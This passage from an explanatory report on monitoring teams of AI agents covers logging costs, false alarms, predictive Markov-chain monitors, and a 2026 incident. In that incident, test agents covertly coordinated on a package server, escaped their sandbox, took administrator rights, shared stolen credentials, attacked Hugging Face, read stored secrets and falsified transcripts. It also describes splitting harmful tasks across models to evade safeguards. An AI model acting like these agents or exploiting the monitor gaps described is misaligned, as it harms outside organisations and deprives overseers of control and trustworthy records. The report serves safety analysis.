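Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. If the bank logged every model call, reasoning step, tool call and exchange between agents, storing and processing the logs would become too expensive to be practical. Even if the bank could pay for this, its record would be incomplete, because the data is held by several companies that do not share it. Arora describes the same problem when agents from different companies negotiate or exchange data. Half of the interaction takes place on another company's system, and he knows of no good tools for monitoring both halves.

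Attackers can exploit the division of work among agents. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which an adversary split harmful programming tasks between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model that would carry out harmful requests. Each model alone produced the vulnerable code in less than 3% of attempts, but together they succeeded in 43%. If different companies host the models, each company sees only its own model's part of the work.

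Reviewing agents' activity after the fact also becomes expensive when there is a lot of it. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI is using AI to search 50 petabytes of data for unauthorised activity by its agents, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

Srikumar and Nguyen cite a cost increase of more than 20% for real-time checking with Anthropic's constitutional classifiers. These models check conversations with Claude for attempts to obtain dangerous information, such as instructions for chemical weapons. The figure is right for the first version, for which Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives 23.7% extra computation. The original paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), estimated the overhead from 1,000 sampled conversations and the company's prices for each model size, assuming an efficient setup.

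The successor adds about 1% to compute, as Srikumar and Nguyen also report. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic's system checks every exchange with a very light classifier that reuses calculations Claude already performs. This classifier sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second one that uses more compute, and the system as a whole flagged 0.05% of queries. Its overhead was 3.5% of the first generation's 23.7%, or about 0.8%, which fits Anthropic's rounded figure.

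These savings may not carry over to teams of agents. The classifiers judge conversations between one user and one model, and the more compute-intensive check runs only if the lighter one finds something suspicious. In the shared-file example, every event looks normal to a check of one agent, so nothing would reach the second stage. Attackers exploited a related weakness in the first version of the classifiers by scattering a harmful request across harmless-looking pieces of a longer text. Cunningham and colleagues responded by judging each answer together with its context. For a team of agents, that context may include all the other agents' messages, which the lighter check would also have to process.

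Using a language model for fewer checks can also reduce detection. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) used simulated agent data to test a lightweight monitor that called a language model only when it found signs of trouble. The monitor made 6% of the calls needed to check every step, but recovered only 43% of the detections. The simulated language model had the error rates of a real one, which recognised all 21 cases of an agent drifting from its goal but only 18% of cases in which an agent's context had become corrupted.

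### More alarms than people can read

The monitor in the earlier table raised 170 alarms in 1,000 runs. If the company does 1,000 runs a day and each alarm takes ten minutes to review, reviewing the alarms would take more than 28 hours a day, enough work for four full-time reviewers. With ten times as many runs, the company would need 36 reviewers.

Adding agents can increase the number of false alarms even if the number of runs stays the same. Suppose each agent has its own monitor, which raises a false alarm in 1% of runs where nothing is wrong, independently of the others. With *n* agents, the chance of at least one false alarm in such a run is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is about 5% for five agents, 63% for 100, and almost 100% for 1,200. To keep the chance at 5% with 100 agents, each monitor's false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.05%, and the monitors would probably miss more real problems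 as a result. In real systems, false alarms about the same message would tend to occur together, so the chance of at least one may be somewhat lower than calculated here.

Current monitors are often far less precise than a reviewer would want. *LumiMAS* (2025) presents a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems and compares it with other methods, including one in which GPT-4o judges every agent's input and output. Across four tests, GPT-4o's false alarm rate ranged from 6.4% to 87.2%. In the test with the lowest rate, it found only 21.2% of the real problems. In the test with the highest rate, it took more than three times as long as in its fastest test.

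*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that monitors that read a model's internal activations have a precision between 0.06 and 0.25 at realistic failure rates, so a reviewer would have to check 4 to 17 alarms, on average, to find one real failure. The paper recommends using these monitors to rank runs so that human reviewers start with the riskiest. Most of its detection tests involve single agents, for example in airline and retail customer service.

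Srikumar and Nguyen point to cybersecurity, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. They propose monitoring agents according to risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets much closer attention than one that summarises meetings. This reduces the load, but it requires knowing which agents are harmless. The reading agent in the shared-file example might well count as low-risk, since it never contacts anyone outside the company.

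### Automated monitors and written evidence

Operators can add monitors as easily as they add agents. If every agent or link has its own monitor and all the monitors run in parallel, detection need not take longer in a large system than in a small one. Monitoring can also be inexpensive. In *AutoRAS* (2026), four language models labelled 100 traces for nine kinds of failure, and 95% to 97% of their labels matched those of human annotators. Labelling all the traces cost between $0.17 and $4.89, depending on the model. The agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy if most labels were "absent", because a monitor that always gave that label would also score well. The traces also came from exam questions and mathematics problems, where failures are easier to define than in open-ended work.

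Teams of agents are easier to monitor in one respect, because they usually have to exchange messages, whereas a single agent can plan privately. Xie and colleagues use these messages in a program that sits between the agents, tracks which claims derive from which earlier ones, and intervenes when a false one spreads. It prevented the team from ending up with the error in at least 89% of runs, without changing who communicates with whom. Such a program would suit the feedback agents well, since all their messages pass through a few fixed links.

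However, messages are incomplete evidence. *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026) proves that even a monitor that knows exactly how often an agent sends each message cannot always determine how much private information the agent gives away. For example, an agent might send "A" half of the time and "B" the other half. It could be choosing at random, which reveals nothing, or it could be sending "A" whenever a customer is ill and "B" otherwise. If half of the customers are ill, the two cases look the same to the monitor, but in the second, a partner who knows the code learns which customers are ill. To distinguish these cases, the monitor needs trustworthy records of what the agent knew when it sent each message.

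Agents may not communicate in text. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that pass internal numerical states directly to one another. Developers have a reason to build such systems, because earlier work reported that they use roughly 50% to 80% fewer tokens than agents that exchange text and run three to seven times faster. A transcript of the study's auction contains the bids but not the private signals that led the agents to bid low.

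### Accuracy and the number of agents

Few experiments measure how a monitor's accuracy changes as agents are added, but larger teams tend to produce longer traces. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tested how well Claude Sonnet 4 could locate failures that occurred at step 5 or later. The model identified the exact step in only 10.8% of these failures when it read raw logs, and in 40.5% when it had a graph showing which steps had influenced which. The study reviewed finished runs and did not vary the number of agents separately.

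Kaur and colleagues did vary the number of agents, in auctions with 25 to 100 bidders in which some formed a cartel. Their monitor's AUROC was 0.917 in the smallest setting and 1.000 in all auctions with 75 or 100 bidders. Detection therefore improved with size, perhaps because the larger auctions supplied more examples of normal communication for calibrating the monitor. The monitor also had two kinds of help that a real market would not offer. First, for every suspicious signal, it had data on how the same bidder behaved without that signal. When the researchers used only the part of the monitor that detects unusual signals, the AUROC was between 0.500 and 0.667. Second, they had the monitor inspect only the transfers in which cartel members were due to communicate. At 100 bidders, this meant 10 or 20 transfers, although there were 9,900 possible sender–receiver pairs.

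*MeshHeal* (2026) tested much larger networks, with up to 576 agents, some of which did poor work without failing outright. Its monitor isolated every such agent at every network size. The experiment increased the number of tasks along with the number of agents to keep the amount of evidence per agent comparable. The result shows that detection can scale when each faulty agent produces bad work of its own and the monitor sees enough of it. A pair like the reader and the sender would produce no such evidence, because each does its own job correctly. Neither experiment tests whether the growing number of links makes a forbidden transfer harder to find. Such a test would hide one transfer in increasingly large teams and measure how often a monitor finds it without knowing where to look.

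## What did the 2026 attack on Hugging Face show about late detection?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had intended to keep the agents offline and apart. But they found one another through an internal server that supplied their software packages, and turned it into a message board, forming a multi-agent system that nobody had designed. OpenAI discovered the attack only after Hugging Face had ended it.

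Two reports on the incident appeared on August 26. OpenAI's technical report covers April to July and is the main source for what the company's staff saw and did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, focuses on the agents' behaviour from July 7 to 13. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or responded to the attack. The evidence on late detection therefore comes mostly from OpenAI itself, although much of it is unflattering to the company.

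The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. METR estimated that about 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Signals and responses

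The table combines the two reports. Times are in UTC.

| Date | Signal | Response |
|---|---|---|
| May 12 | An agent leaves a note on the package server, asking others for a missing file | None |
| May 26 | Agents use the server to reach the internet | An internal team notices board activity and forbidden internet access at about this time |
| June 27 | A security tool reports a scan of the internal network | Staff trace it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advise that the run need not stop |
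| July 4–5 | Heavy agent traffic brings the server down | Staff find that agents had gained administrator rights, and rebuild the server |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and open a new board | None |
| July 10 | Agents share 14 working Hugging Face credentials on the board | None |
| July 11–13 | Agents take data from Hugging Face and run commands on its servers | Hugging Face locks them out on July 13 |
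| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | OpenAI asks the next day, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A security tool reports unusual account activity around the package server | OpenAI investigates and begins to stop the runs |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | OpenAI informs Hugging Face, and the public a day later |

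The repair of July 5 and 6 dealt with the server but not with the agents' behaviour. Staff removed the shared password and blocked the route agents had used to become administrators. Rebuilding the server also erased the message board, but only as a side effect, because the leaders of the response did not know how important the board was. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 that day, and by 00:06 agents had reached the internet again. According to OpenAI, the agents that rebuilt the board ran on a model that had been in training while the earlier board existed, so they may have learned to look for such channels.

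The attack also slowed at about 01:30 on July 12, when a large share of the agents, including some of the most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR suspects that an outside process ended their runs but does not know which one. No known alarm caused the stop, and OpenAI's timeline contains no alert between July 5 and July 19.

### Where the time went

A reactive monitor must detect a problem, decide what to do and stop it before the harm occurs. The timestamps in OpenAI's report make it possible to test this time condition.

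| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First note on the board to the investigation of July 5 | 54 days |
| Network-scan alert to the first data taken from Hugging Face | 14 days |
| Renewed internet access to the first data taken from Hugging Face | 76.5 hours |
| First data taken from Hugging Face to OpenAI's next alert | 8 days, 7 hours |
| That alert to the first steps to stop the runs | 5 hours, 34 minutes |

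Agents regained internet access at 00:06 on July 8. Counting from then, OpenAI had 76.5 hours before the first data left Hugging Face. Its next alert came at 276 hours, so even an instant response would have been more than a week too late to prevent that first loss of data.

Detection was fast enough, however, if measured from June 26, when the agents first gained administrator access. A security tool raised an alert the next day, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and staff traced the activity to the right evaluation. The response failed because they let the evaluation continue. Correcting either this failure in June or the detection failure in July might have prevented the attack.

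The attack is weaker evidence for predictive monitoring than it may seem. Stopping the runs on June 27 did not require forecasting an attack on Hugging Face, because the agents were already using a forbidden channel. A reactive monitor would have been early enough if its alarm had led to a pause.

Later activity by agents inside OpenAI's own network triggered the July 19 alert, which did not concern Hugging Face either. Staff discovered the connection to the attack only when they found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Without that later intrusion, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover its part in the attack.

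Agents also did harm in the hours after this alert. The security tool raised the alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. In between, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also took control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving that family of research models, but it found one more version running and stopped it on July 29.

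### Seventy thousand messages

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and July 13. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. At 30 seconds per item, one person would need about 583 hours, or 73 eight-hour working days, to read everything. Keeping up with the board while it was active would have required about five people reading around the clock.

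The agents split files into fragments, so the board's 70,000 messages and files occupied about 1.2 million entries on the server. At 30 seconds per entry, a reviewer would need about 10,000 hours to read them all. The reviewer first needs software that puts the fragments back together.

Detecting the board would have required much less reading than understanding it. OpenAI had not allowed these agents to communicate, so a single message was enough to show that something was wrong. Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, which one person could have read in about ten hours. That person would still have finished about two days before the first data left Hugging Face.

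Nobody was looking for such messages. Agents could post them with the same permissions they needed to install software, so checking each agent's permissions would not have raised an alarm. To detect the messages, the monitor would have needed a rule about communication between runs and access to the server's records.

The agents quickly turned to the attack once it began. Early on July 11, when one of them confirmed that it could extract files from Hugging Face, about 20% of the agents on the board were involved. METR found that participation then climbed to over 90%. By that afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack. A monitor tracking discussion topics would have easily detected this shift, but the first credentials from Hugging Face's own systems had appeared on the board at 05:04, only 26 minutes after the first leak.

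A monitor that tracked only the agents' test scores would have missed the attack. The agents believed that an automated grader would check how they had obtained their answers, and much of their work was an attempt to get around this check, but OpenAI's version of the test didn't have one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concludes that the whole effort did not improve the agents' scores.

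### Which warnings existed before the attack?

Some staff at the company had seen direct evidence of parts of the campaign, but the evidence was spread among different people and no one recognised the whole. One team saw the message board in late May, and the staff on call in June knew that agents were using it, but the people who led the response in July did not understand its importance. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes agents hacking through systems for two months without anyone realising what they were doing, which is accurate only for the campaign as a whole.

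OpenAI conceded in its technical report that, with hindsight, some of these signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but wrote in the accompanying article that they "should have". The stronger wording seems justified for June 27, since staff had by then connected the network scan with the board. Their decision is partly excusable because an evaluation of hacking ability naturally produces activity that looks like hacking. But the test did not call for agents to communicate with one another or use a shared server to reach other systems.

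The list of tasks contained a less direct warning. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. These accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to appear there as one that some model had solved:

(0.93 / 198) ÷ (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

OpenAI could have compiled the list of unsolved tasks from earlier results. The benchmark's creators had also warned that some tasks might be impossible, and METR puts their estimate at roughly 30% to 40% of the target programs. Nobody had established that agents given such tasks would search so persistently for a way to cheat. OpenAI later found that an agent was more likely to join the board if its task was hard and if the company let it reason for longer.

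The association is strong, but an alarm based on it would often have been wrong. METR reports that OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved task. Even if these included all 1,200 agents on the board, almost three quarters of the alarms would have been false if every agent with an unsolved task had triggered one. With more agents, the share of false alarms would have been higher.

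The list would have been more useful for changing the test. OpenAI could have shortened the runs on these tasks or given the agents a safe way to stop. Removing the tasks altogether would have made new abilities harder to detect, because a stronger model can show one by solving a task that no earlier model has solved. OpenAI now says it is training agents to recognise impossible tasks and either ask for clarification or stop.

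A third warning appeared in one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model, which OpenAI reviewed after the incident. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents had stayed roughly constant, but serious cases, such as agents sharing data, had risen sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding infrastructure had also become more frequent. The agents had sometimes earned a reward for such behaviour, which made it more likely to recur. A monitor that counted only the total number of unauthorised messages would have missed these increases.

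This trend may give warning of an attack, but nobody has tested it as a predictor. OpenAI described it for a run that it already knew had led to an attack. To learn how much warning the trend gives, researchers would need to know how often serious communication increases in training runs that do not lead to one. OpenAI also searched the records with monitoring methods that it had improved after learning what to look for, so the trend might have been less obvious with its earlier methods.

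### Would current monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI had already been using models to monitor other models' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. It monitored many training runs and most internal use of its coding agents this way, but not the evaluations that led to the attack. The company claims its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

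In a later replay of the recorded activity, the expanded system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the breach, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*.

Based on the two reports, a monitor reading the agents' reasoning would plausibly have noticed something wrong. Agents wrote openly about the board and about cheating, and some stated that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. METR found that the agents showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, though many wanted to manipulate other parts of their records. OpenAI also tested another safeguard on recorded runs, a model that reviews certain actions before they take effect. In preliminary experiments, the reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in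 each run tested.

But the claim about the earlier alarm is OpenAI's own counterfactual, and METR neither saw OpenAI's report before publication nor examined how well its safeguards work. OpenAI also writes that, for its review, it specifically improved its monitor's recall for the types of behaviour that occurred in this incident. A high score on this incident is therefore weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect the next one.

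Replaying an attack also cannot measure precision. If a monitor raised false alarms on 1% of 20,000 harmless runs, staff would have 200 alarms to examine, which would take 100 hours at 30 minutes each. Cybersecurity tests are especially likely to cause false alarms because the agents are supposed to look for and exploit weaknesses.

An earlier alarm helps only if somebody acts on it. The June 27 alert came 14 days before the attack, far more than the 30 hours in the replay, but did not prevent it. OpenAI's claim therefore depends as much on its new rules for staff as on its new monitor.

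Under those rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they should pause the activity. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page.

If both steps took their full 30 minutes, staff would pause the agents about an hour after the monitor detected a problem, plus however long the shutdown takes. That would have been fast enough on July 8, when the agents still needed 76.5 hours to obtain data from Hugging Face. It would have been too slow if the first alarm had come with the first leak on July 11, because the stolen credentials were on the board 26 minutes later. The 30-minute limits can work if the monitor detects the steps that lead up to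 an attack.

An incident on September 20 tested the new system. During training, an agent got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This incident involved one agent, whereas the July attack involved hundreds. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that the monitor flagged the breach after about 15 minutes and a person began examining it three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours. If the alert belonged to the most severe class, the company's own rule called for a pause after about 50 minutes.

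Detection was also less complete than this one case suggests. OpenAI found other agents that had reached outside services in a similar way, and its monitor had not assigned all of these cases the expected severity. Some alerts had also been misread because an agent's failure to get the information it wanted was taken as a sign that it had not reached the outside service, even though its requests had gone out. After the incident, OpenAI suspended the training of its most advanced models. The September incident is better evidence than the replay because nobody knew in advance what the monitor would have to find. It supports the claim that detection has become much faster, but not that OpenAI can reliably stop agents in time.

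### How much could the investigators establish?

METR's investigation was itself a review after the fact. Three researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI, where they had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and the contents of the main message board. This was too much for any team to read in that time, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

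These agents produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told The Indian Express that the AI analysis was "very credulous". The researchers checked what they could by hand, but they warn that errors probably remain and that they might not have noticed if an analysis agent had lied.

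The transcripts were not fully reliable either. Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them. All the falsifications METR found were small and easy to recognise, but a more skilful one would have been harder to find. Many transcripts also lacked short stretches of activity. METR estimates that it had slightly more than 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

These problems affect some findings less than others. The number of messages comes from the stored board, and METR could check its coverage by tracing 100 randomly chosen messages back to the agents that wrote them. Judgements about motives depend more on interpretation. OpenAI's technical report describes agents looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. A monitor designed only to catch agents looking for solutions might therefore miss part of the behaviour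 that led to the attack.

OpenAI also limited the inquiry by choosing the dates it covered, excluding questions about its own response and reserving the right to remove confidential information from the report. METR says it accepted no payment apart from free computing credits, and that no removal affected its conclusions except where it says so. It also acknowledges considering how its report might affect other companies' willingness to invite outside investigators. The Indian Express criticises the narrow scope, which left out most of the two months before the attack. No independent account of comparable depth covers those months or the decision of June 27.

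The work was expensive even with these limits. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript.

### Older breaches in the logs

OpenAI searched its records and found a breach that happened before the attack on Hugging Face. On June 18, an agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got around blocks on an Australian website for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached some non-public files, but ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that they contained no individual private or financial data.

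OpenAI discovered the breach on August 11, 54 days after it occurred. It informed the Australian government 30 days after that, so more than a third of the total delay came after detection. ITPro quotes the company as saying it spent this time "validating and investigating the facts". According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, the message went to a public inbox that officials checked once a day, and the agency took five more days to alert the national cyber security centre.

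OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began, and informed Hugging Face the same day. The comparison with Medicare is not entirely fair, because the July attack was much larger and Hugging Face had already found it. A single agent that briefly visits a website leaves far fewer traces than 700 agents working together, so a large group's activity can be easier to notice, even though it is harder to follow in detail.

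Mediafax reports that OpenAI expects the ongoing wider review to last several months and has found agents that used exposed passwords or got around subscription barriers. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Broke Boundaries, Costing OpenAI $500K Daily*, reports that the company has notified more than 100 organisations, which can still change their passwords and repair weaknesses. At about $500,000 a day, three months of the search would cost about $45 million.

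## How can a monitor calculate the chance of a future violation?

A predictive monitor can use records of earlier runs to calculate the chance of a future violation, whereas the alarms in OpenAI's timeline concerned things agents had already done. The usual tool is a Markov chain, a model in which a system moves between a few states and the chance of each move depends only on the current state.

### A chain with four states

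Suppose a single agent handles all of the company's customer feedback. Staff label each step in its old traces as one of four states. The agent is "safe" while its working notes contain no personal data and "elevated" while they do. "Violation" means personal data has left the company, and "done" means the agent has finished without a leak.

The staff then count the moves between states. If the agent was in the elevated state 200 times and leaked data at the next step 20 of those times, the estimated chance of that move is 20/200, or 0.1. The other figures, also invented, are calculated the same way.

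| From | To safe | To elevated | To violation | To done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Elevated | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

A run that reaches "violation" or "done" stays there. Mathematicians call such states absorbing.

Let *s* be the chance of an eventual violation from the safe state and *e* the chance from the elevated state. Each is an average of the chances after the next step, weighted by how likely each move is:

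*s* = 0.7*s* + 0.2*e*

*e* = 0.2*s* + 0.5*e* + 0.1

The first equation gives *s* = (2/3)*e*. Putting this into the second gives (11/30)*e* = 0.1, so *e* = 3/11, or about 27%, and *s* = 2/11, or about 18%.

For larger chains, a computer solves all the equations at once with the formula *B* = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹*R*. *I* is the identity matrix, *Q* contains the chances of moving between states in which the agent is still working, and *R* contains the chances of moving straight to a violation. The inverse gives the expected number of steps in each working state. An agent that starts safe spends an average of 1.82 steps in the elevated state, with a 0.1 chance of a leak at each step, so its total chance of a leak is again 1.82 × 0.1, or about 18%.

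The monitor can also look only a few steps ahead. From the elevated state, the chance of a violation within two steps is 0.1 for an immediate leak plus 0.5 × 0.1 for staying elevated and then leaking, or 0.15 in total. Repeating the calculation gives:

| Steps ahead | From safe | From elevated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 10% |
| 2 | 2% | 15% |
| 5 | 8.6% | 21.2% |
| 10 | 14.5% | 25.02% |
| No limit | 18.2% | 27.3% |

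Suppose the monitor raises an alarm when the chance of a violation exceeds 0.25. If it looks ahead without limit, it lets a safe agent continue and raises an alarm as soon as the agent enters the elevated state. If it looks only two steps ahead, it never raises an alarm. It must look at least ten steps ahead to raise one.

Small changes to the threshold often make no difference. With no limit on the horizon, the monitor can return only two forecasts for an agent that is still working, so any threshold between 2/11 and 3/11 produces the same alarms. The monitor stops every run at the start if the threshold is below 2/11, and stops none if it is above 3/11.

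Even a perfectly estimated chain produces many false alarms. Of 330 runs that start safe, 220 become elevated and trigger an alarm. If nobody intervened, 60 of these would end in a leak and 160 would not. The monitor therefore catches every leak, but its precision is only 27%, and it interrupts 59% of the 270 runs that would not have leaked. The average lead time is almost four steps, although 37% of the leaks come at the step right after the alarm. Whether the monitor is worthwhile depends on how much harm a leak does compared with an interrupted run.

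### ProbGuard

Wang, Poskitt, Wei and Sun apply this method in ProbGuard, which they first published as Pro2Guard. They describe each state by the answers to yes-or-no questions. For the household agent that must not leave a lit stove for more than ten minutes, the questions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether the time limit has passed. An expert chooses the questions and rules out impossible moves between states, such as a crashed car going on to reach its destination.

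The software then counts moves in recorded runs. In the stove example, 31 of 184 moves from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to the stove being on, or about 17%.

Counting alone is risky when a move is rare. If the company had seen its agent in the elevated state only ten times, there would be a 35% chance that none of those moves was a leak, and the chain would then treat leaks as impossible. ProbGuard reduces this problem by adding one to the count of every move that the expert considers possible:

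*p*(*i* → *j*) = (*n*ᵢⱼ + 1) / (*n*ᵢ + *k*ᵢ)

Here *n*ᵢⱼ is the number of recorded moves from state *i* to state *j*, *n*ᵢ is the total number of recorded moves from *i*, and *k*ᵢ is the number of different moves possible from *i*. If none of ten recorded moves from a state was a leak, and four different moves are possible, the estimated chance that the next move from that state is a leak is 1/14, or about 7%.

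During a run, ProbGuard looks up the probability that the agent will stay safe and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.75, it intervenes when the chance of a violation exceeds 0.25. A higher θ makes the monitor stricter. The monitor can stop the agent or add to its prompt a warning that identifies the rule, the current state and the risky move.

If the algorithm keeps collecting traces until it meets a stated condition, the calculated chance of staying safe is guaranteed to be within ε of the true chance with probability at least 1 − δ. The researchers calculate how many traces this requires for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. For household agents, the guarantee requires between 530 and about 100,000 traces. For driving, it would require an impractical number, but a weaker guarantee requires 185 to 1,016. The experiments used only 30 traces per scenario, so neither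 guarantee applies to their results, as the researchers acknowledge. An error of 0.1 could also put the calculated risk on the wrong side of a threshold. With a true risk of 27% and a threshold of 25%, the monitor could calculate a risk anywhere from 17% to 37%.

The published warning times come from Apollo, a self-driving system run in a simulator. Apollo combines neural networks with hand-written rules and does not use a language model. ProbGuard warned of every violation in seven scenarios, involving three traffic laws and a rule against collisions. The researchers measured false alarms separately, on safe runs from six other kinds of situation.

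| Threshold θ | Shortest average warning | Median scenario | Longest average warning | False alarms on safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 s | 6.22 s | 15.84 s | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 s | 9.33 s | 23.02 s | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 s | 15.84 s | 38.66 s | 100% |

At θ = 0.3, the only one of these thresholds without false alarms, the monitor gave less than a second of warning in three of the seven scenarios. The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, came at another threshold, where the monitor also raised an alarm on every safe run, so its alarms didn't distinguish dangerous runs from safe ones.

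The household experiment did test a language-model agent. It ran on GPT-4o mini and carried out tasks from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household jobs with possible hazards.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stops the agent, θ = 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
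| Stops the agent, θ = 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warns the agent, θ = 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented almost all unsafe runs, but it also prevented more than four fifths of the tasks the agent would otherwise have completed. Warning the agent at the same threshold cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and preserved about four fifths of those tasks. This suggests a rough forecast can be useful if the response to it is mild. The warning also reminds the agent of the rule, so some of the improvement may come from the reminder rather than the timing of the forecast. Giving an agent the same reminders at random times would help separate the two effects.

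### SafetyDrift

ProbGuard needs an expert to choose questions for each task. Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026), in *SafetyDrift*, use the same three dimensions for every task:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data that the agent has read so far, on a five-level scale from nothing to login credentials.
- Tool escalation is the most powerful kind of tool it has used so far, from reading files to writing them, running code and using the network.
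- Reversibility is whether people could still undo its actions fully, partly or not at all.

The first two dimensions can only rise. An agent that has read a password stays at that level for the rest of the run, even if it never uses the password. The three dimensions give 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations, and twelve rules sort these into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. Reading sensitive data counts as mild, while reading it and making an irreversible network request, such as sending an email, counts as violated.

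The researchers ran an agent based on Claude Sonnet on 40 office and technical tasks in a simulated environment and collected 357 traces. Fixed rules assigned the risk level for 85% of the steps, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku, classified the rest. They used 285 traces to estimate the chain and kept 72 for testing.

In this chain, every agent eventually commits a violation because there is no state for a finished task. Removing "done" from the four-state example would likewise raise the chance of an eventual leak from 18% to 100%. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore limit the claim to agents that run indefinitely, and base their monitor on the chance of a violation within a fixed number of steps.

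In the researchers' first results, the chance of a violation within five steps was unexpectedly higher from the mild level (46.3%) than from the critical level (29.5%). This was because mild states were especially common in research and communication tasks, where every run ended in a violation, while critical states occurred in all kinds of task. The researchers therefore estimated a separate chain for each kind of task.

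| Kind of task | Runs | Violations | Chance of a violation within five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and communication | 100 | 100 | 85.1% from mild, 96.9% from elevated |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 56% to 67% |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | Below 5% |
| Code debugging | 67 | 2 | Below 5% |

On the test traces, the resulting monitor detected 94.7% of violations (36 of 38), an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8% of safe runs (4 of 34). A keyword filter detected 44.7% of violations, with a false alarm rate of 55.9%. Claude Haiku, judging one step at a time, detected 52.6%, with 38.2% false alarms. When it was also given the three most recent actions, it detected 57.9%, but its false alarm rate rose to 47.1%. The chain-based monitor needs less than a thousandth of a millisecond to look up a probability, while Claude Haiku took about 600 milliseconds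 per step.

However, the kind of task alone predicts violations about as well. Across all 357 runs, a monitor that flagged every data-handling and communication run before the first step would catch 180 of 186 violations (96.8%) and raise false alarms on 20 of 171 sound runs (11.7%). The chain may still help to time an intervention, but its detection rate does not show that it learned much from the agents' behaviour. This matches what Shi and Assunção found for coding agents.

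The labels make the task easier still, because they record which tool the agent used but not what it wrote. If an agent reads a customer file, removes all personal data and emails the summary, the run counts as a violation. Most communication tasks require the agent to send something out, which may be why all 100 communication runs count as violations. Some of the language model's apparent misses may also have been correct judgements about harmless emails. A fairer test would check the content of each email and compare runs of the same task that end differently.

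### Sampling possible futures

Alamdari and colleagues estimate the chance of a violation without building a chain. At each step, their monitor samples several possible continuations from the agent's own language model and counts how many would break a rule. The model generates each continuation from the full history, so nobody has to decide in advance which parts of the past matter.

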